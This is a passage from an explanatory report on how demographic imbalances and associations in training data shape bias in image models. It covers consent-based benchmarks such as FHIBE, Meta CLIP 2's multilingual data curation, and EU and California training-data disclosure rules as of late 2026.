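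bias for a word = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

For each word, they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, until 100 clearly showed one man or one woman, or until they reached 500 pictures in total. They then used the share of those clear pictures that showed women.

Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts each word's bias in the model from its share of women in the data. The measure of fit, R², compares the line's errors with those of a much cruder prediction, the average bias for every word:

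R² = 1 − (sum of the line's squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

If the squared errors add up to 100 for the crude prediction and 36 for the line, R² is 0.64. The 57 to 71% mentioned earlier for CLIP is R² as a percentage, and it varied with which pictures of men and women the researchers used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line added only 1 to 3 percentage points.

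Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. More exactly, it accounts for 60 to 70% of the *differences between words*. R² doesn't measure how strong the bias is, or whether a model exaggerates what is in its data. Suppose women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures for three jobs, and a generator shows women 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, even though the generator exaggerates both stereotypes.

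The fit also does not prove that the data caused the bias. Pictures of nurses mostly show women across much of the web, so counts from one web dataset would probably predict the bias of a model trained on another. The versions of Stable Diffusion tested, for example, were trained on parts of LAION-5B, and the researchers assumed that LAION-5B's mix of words and people was similar to LAION-400M's.

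*CLIP the Bias* provides some of the missing evidence, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues changed the associations in the data and saw the model's bias fall. But it fell by much less than an R² of 0.6 to 0.7 might suggest. One possible reason is that they measured the largest gap for any occupation, while the R² describes the pattern across thousands of words. Another is that the balancing was imperfect, since it relied on software to recognise gender and jobs. Models may also learn many associations indirectly, as in the example of pilots, cockpits and machines. Girrbach and colleagues also suspect that such indirect links account for some of the bias their linear fit does not explain.

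They tried the same analysis for race and got no clear result, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. Suppose a word has 100 usable pictures and a group makes up 2% of the people in them on average. By chance alone, the group could easily appear anywhere from zero to five times, with a 13% chance of not appearing at all. A word with no real association could then seem to exclude the group or to include it at more than twice the usual rate. This noise hides any real relationship, so a group's scarcity in the dataset makes it harder to measure what models learn about that group from the data. The unclear result is therefore no reason to think that racial associations in data are harmless.

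### Skewed emotions in a balanced dataset

Experiments on facial expressions compare the two kinds of imbalance directly. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, point out that public datasets for this task usually have similar numbers of men and women overall but not for each emotion. In AffectNet, by FairFace's labels, women make up 50.5% of the 282,853 training pictures, but 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones.

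For *Biased Heritage*, the same researchers and others made altered versions of AffectNet. They began with equal numbers from each group for every emotion and then introduced three kinds of skew:

- one group's share rose or fell equally for all emotions;
- its share changed only among happy faces;
- its share rose among angry faces and fell among sad ones, or the reverse.

They did this separately for women and for white people, at 11 levels ranging from none of the pictures to all of them. For each attribute, they kept the total number of pictures and the mix of emotions the same. With three repetitions, this gave 198 pairs of datasets and models.

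Most measures of model bias rose more when particular emotions were skewed than when a group's overall share changed, and they usually rose most when two emotions were skewed in opposite directions. Across all the experiments, the strength of the association in the data had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.70 with the measures of model bias, compared with −0.15 to 0.15 for overall imbalance. An earlier study by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found that overall gender shares hardly mattered except in extreme cases.

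Those correlations exaggerate the contrast. In two thirds of the experiments, the researchers deliberately skewed particular emotions, so overall shares changed relatively little while the models' bias changed a lot. When they looked only at the experiments on overall shares, one measure of model bias had a correlation of 0.83 with the imbalance. That measure is based on how far each group's accuracy falls short of the best group's, which is close to what people usually mean by a performance gap. The researchers warn that their measures may miss some effects of unequal shares.

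Every model had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so even a model whose AffectNet pictures showed only men had already been trained on pictures of women. Smiles and frowns look fairly similar on everyone, so a model can learn to recognize them in one group from pictures of another. Telling two individuals apart probably depends more on training on pictures of many people like them. The finding that associations matter more than shares is convincing for facial expressions, but it should not be assumed to hold for face recognition.

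In the experiments, the models trained on the most skewed data tended to be less fair and to make more mistakes overall, which is evidence against a necessary trade-off between fairness and accuracy. For example, a model that has learned to treat a man's face as a sign of anger will misread both calm men and angry women.

### When a head count predicts harm

Unequal shares in the data are a useful warning when a group is nearly absent and the model has to learn from pictures of that group for its task. They are a weaker warning when the group has a moderate share, or when the model can learn much the same thing from pictures of other people.

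Each group's share of the training data also helps predict a model's output when the input doesn't settle the answer. A random ImageNet picture gives no reason to choose "man" over "woman", and a blurry face leaves the person's race uncertain. In such cases the model tends to choose the group that was most common in training, and a program that always returns the most likely answer can turn a modest majority in the data into nearly all of the output. Correcting the shares is a sensible remedy for this, and *SigLIP 2* suggests that it can work at full scale.

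The number of people from each group in a dataset is a poor guide to the stereotypes a model will reproduce. Predicting whether an image generator will draw nurses as women requires counting the women among the nurses in its training data. That takes labels for what people are doing as well as for who they are, and enough pictures of each combination. Even these counts would not address Gebru's wider point that a balanced system can still harm people. For example, a shop that uses a perfectly balanced emotion detector to pick out "angry" customers could harm them, because a scowl is weak evidence of what someone is about to do.

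## Recruited participants, worldwide crawls and disclosure rules, 2021–2026

Audits of web datasets have to guess people's race and gender because nobody asked the people pictured. Meta and Sony avoided guessing by paying participants who described themselves. Another team at Meta kept scraping the web but selected pictures with captions in hundreds of languages. Lawmakers in the European Union and California passed rules on what developers must disclose about their training data. Only the worldwide crawl supplies billions of training pictures, and its builders published no count of the people in them.

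### People who agreed to take part

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) introduced Casual Conversations, a set of 45,186 videos of 3,011 adults talking about everyday topics. The participants were paid actors in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond who agreed to the use of their likenesses. They reported their own age and gender, and eight raters judged their skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. About a third of the participants have light skin, about a third medium and about a third dark.

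The researchers used the videos to test the top five entries in a contest to build software that detects deepfakes. They scored each system by the logarithm of a weighted version of precision, the share of "fake" labels that are right, so scores closer to zero are better. The contest winner scored −1.43 for people with the lightest skin type and −3.10 for those with the darkest. All five systems did worst on the darkest type, but they did better on type IV than on the lighter types II and III, so performance didn't fall steadily as skin got darker.

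Hazirbas and colleagues allow only testing with the dataset, not training on its labels, because it is fairly small and comes from one country. (A later paper that added transcripts, *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), nevertheless describes the data as suitable for training speech models.)

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which *Nature* published in 2025, covers more of the world. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. They come from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The contractors who recruited them had to pay them at least their local minimum wage.

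Every participant signed a consent form, and Sony had recruiters warn participants that strangers could misuse the pictures, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants can withdraw later and keep their pay. Sony then releases a new version of the dataset without their pictures and tells users to delete the old one. Withdrawal cannot undo research or software already produced with the pictures.

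Sony's rules also left many people out. Participants had to be adults, pass a short English test and own or borrow a fairly modern digital camera or phone. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, which has about 17% of the world's population, and of California, Texas, Illinois and Washington, which together have more than a quarter of the US population. Privacy laws may explain some of these exclusions, so careful consent can narrow who takes part even in a project meant to include everyone.

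The organisers aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in each of 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. They ended up with more young people and more people of African and Asian ancestry than planned, and fewer older people. People with lighter skin are under-represented, the reverse of the usual skew in web datasets.

With 1,981 people, the 50 combinations average about 40 people each. If a system fails for 10% of the people in a group of 40, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. FHIBE can reveal a large failure in one of these groups, but could easily miss a small one.

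Nature Asia reports that the researchers compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found that FHIBE set a higher standard for diversity and consent. According to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*, none of the existing datasets fully met Sony's standards. This finding concerns how developers collect pictures, not how accurate their models are. Sony designed FHIBE to meet these standards, so its good result is unsurprising.

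Self-reported data could also improve the audits of web datasets. Correcting the estimated share of white people in LAION-5B requires knowing how often a classifier mislabels people, and people's own descriptions are a better check than other raters' guesses. But FHIBE's terms forbid both inferring participants' race or gender and testing software that categorises people by their biometric traits. Casual Conversations is more useful for checking gender and age labels. Hazirbas and colleagues tested gender and age classifiers on it, but they did not record race.

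### What recruiting costs at web scale

Collecting FHIBE's pictures cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000, which raises the average to about $74. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project.

The table applies the $30 figure to the sizes of some web datasets and leaves out the fixed costs.

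| Pictures to replace | Number | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 | $3.3 million |
| ImageNet contest set | 1.28 million | $38 million |
| Pictures of people in LAION-400M | 107.5 million | $3.2 billion |
| All of LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | $176 billion |

The last row exaggerates the problem, since many of LAION-5B's pictures show no people and so don't require consent. Pictures for pretraining would also need fewer labels than FHIBE's, which could make them cheaper. But the number of participants needed is also a limit. FHIBE has about five pictures per person, and at that rate, replacing the pictures of people in LAION-400M would take about 21 million participants.

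A large company could afford to recruit enough participants for a dataset the size of ImageNet's contest set and use it in a final round of training. In *CLIP the Bias*, a short final round on balanced data was enough to shift a model's default gender. Those experiments didn't use data from recruited participants, so this is only a plausible use. FHIBE itself can't be used this way, except by people developing methods to detect or reduce bias.

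### Inclusion and surveillance

Recruiting under-represented people can expose them to new risks. Their faces become available to strangers, and developers may use the pictures to improve face recognition. If police already watch a group closely, software that recognises its members more accurately could make them easier to track. People in that group might reasonably prefer to stay out of the data. The objection to including them is stronger when nobody asks them, as with IBM's Diversity in Faces.

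One reply is that poor recognition gives little protection. Police can still use a system that works badly on a group, and its mistakes can lead them to the wrong person. A test set with enough people from that group can expose the problem before anyone buys the system.

Consent and restrictions on use can also reduce the danger to participants. Sony forbids users from identifying anyone in FHIBE or using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or detecting suspicious behaviour. These rules are sensible but hard to enforce. Hutiri and Hoag write that Sony will record who downloads the dataset and why, but will not track how they use it.

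The reply is fairly convincing for a test set of about 2,000 willing adults. It is much weaker for recruiting millions of people to train face recognition, because participants cannot consent for the other people police might later scan. Restricting police use of the technology would protect people whether or not their pictures are in the data.

### Selecting pictures in hundreds of languages

In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead broadened a web dataset without contacting anyone. Meta's earlier CLIP models had used only English captions. For Meta CLIP 2, the team made a separate list of words and phrases for each language, using Wikipedia in 329 languages and WordNet in 31. Software identified the language of each picture's alt-text and searched the text for entries on that language's list.

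The software then thinned out pictures of common subjects. For an entry that matches more than t captions, the chance of selection is

p = t ÷ number of matching captions

and for any rarer entry it is 1. A caption often matches several entries, each of which gives it another chance:

chance of keeping the pair = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If 17 million English captions contain "wedding" and t is 170,000, the figure Meta had used for English, the word gives each caption a 1% chance of being kept. A caption that also contains a rarer phrase with a 20% chance has an overall chance of 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or about 21%.

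The same threshold would be too high for a language with fewer captions. If only 10,000 Yoruba captions contained the word for a wedding, all of them would stay, and common subjects would dominate the Yoruba data. The team therefore set t separately for each language, so that rare entries made up about 6% of matches in every one. In tests on a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points compared with using the English threshold for every language. Scores on the multilingual tests rose by 1.3 points at most.

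This procedure balances subjects within each language, but it does not balance languages or groups of people. English still supplies 44% of the pairs. Because the procedure does not use a CLIP filter, a caption in Yoruba, for example, no longer has to score well with a model trained mainly on other languages.

The table compares large models trained on different parts of the data.

| Training data | Pairs processed | Dollar Street | Landmarks | GeoDE | ImageNet |
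|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% | 80.4% |
| Non-English | 17 billion | 35.7% | 68.6% | 91.7% | 71.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% | 81.3% |

The gain on landmarks is very large, and most of it came without extra training. On Dollar Street's household items, worldwide data made almost no difference. The GeoDE score improved by 0.9 points with equal training but not at all with more training. Chuang and colleagues suggest that GeoDE scores had little room to rise, which is plausible at over 93%. That can't explain the Dollar Street result, since the model still got more than 60% of those items wrong. The reason may be that even a worldwide crawl reaches few poor homes.

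Chuang and colleagues also conclude that English and non-English data can help each other. The results support this for the large model, but only when it processed more than twice as many pairs. With equal training, worldwide data lowered its ImageNet score by 0.9 points. A smaller model lost 0.7 points even with the extra training. The approach therefore removes the trade-off between English and worldwide performance for developers who have enough computing to train a larger model for longer. Repeating rare languages, as in one of the WebLI-100B experiments, raises their share with less computing.

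The paper gives no count of the people in the data by race, gender, age or skin type. The team used a face detector to remove "human biometrics", but does not explain whether this meant blurring faces or discarding whole pictures. Blurring would leave the people in the dataset but make their faces useless for an audit. Discarding pictures would change who appears in the dataset, particularly if the detector missed some groups more often than others.

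The audit of LAION-5B found that including more languages doesn't guarantee a different mix of people either. Meta released its word lists and code, so outside researchers could apply them to a public web archive and count the people in the resulting dataset. That would give a useful estimate for Meta's own data, though not a direct count.

### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 don't set a required share for any group, and their text doesn't make developers publish demographic figures. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

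| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Sufficiently representative data for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | A public summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Has applied to new models since August 2025 |
| AB 2013 | A public summary of a generative system's training data | In force, under legal challenge |

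Some systems that employers use to choose job applicants count as high-risk. Article 10 requires a high-risk system's data to suit the people its developer intends it to be used on. The baseline is therefore the intended population rather than the world population or equal shares. A hiring tool for Portugal could meet the rule with data that would be badly skewed for Brazil. A developer may need to count people to show that its data is representative, but the article does not require it to publish the counts.

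In 2026 the EU postponed this rule to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect in July.

They also gave developers more freedom to look for bias. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, developers may process sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article expressly creates no duty to look for bias in models and systems that are not high-risk.

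These conditions protect people, but they make it hard to give outside researchers the labels behind a count. They do not appear to stop a company from publishing totals, and they do not justify leaving out gender and age, which are not among the special categories of data the article covers.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, including those that accept images. It requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, in a format set by the European Commission's AI Office, but does not mention the demographics of the people in that content.

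California's law is more specific about what a summary must contain. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, lists 12 items, including the data's sources, approximate size and collection dates. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes personal information and describe the data's general characteristics or the types of labels used. A company could answer every item without estimating how many of the people pictured are women. The law covers only generative AI, so it may not apply to a CLIP model used just to sort pictures.

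Elon Musk's xAI has challenged the law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. California replies that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases might come from. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to block the law. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

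OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and xAI's summary also uses broad groups. Such summaries may help an artist learn where a company gets its pictures, but they cannot show which groups of people are scarce in the data. They therefore give little support to California's argument about bias, at least where the bias comes from who is pictured.

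A company could estimate the demographics of its dataset from a random sample of 10,000 people. Apart from labelling errors, this would put each group's estimated share within about one percentage point of its true value, whether the full dataset had a million people or a billion. The company could publish its method, the number of unclear cases and a range for each group's share.
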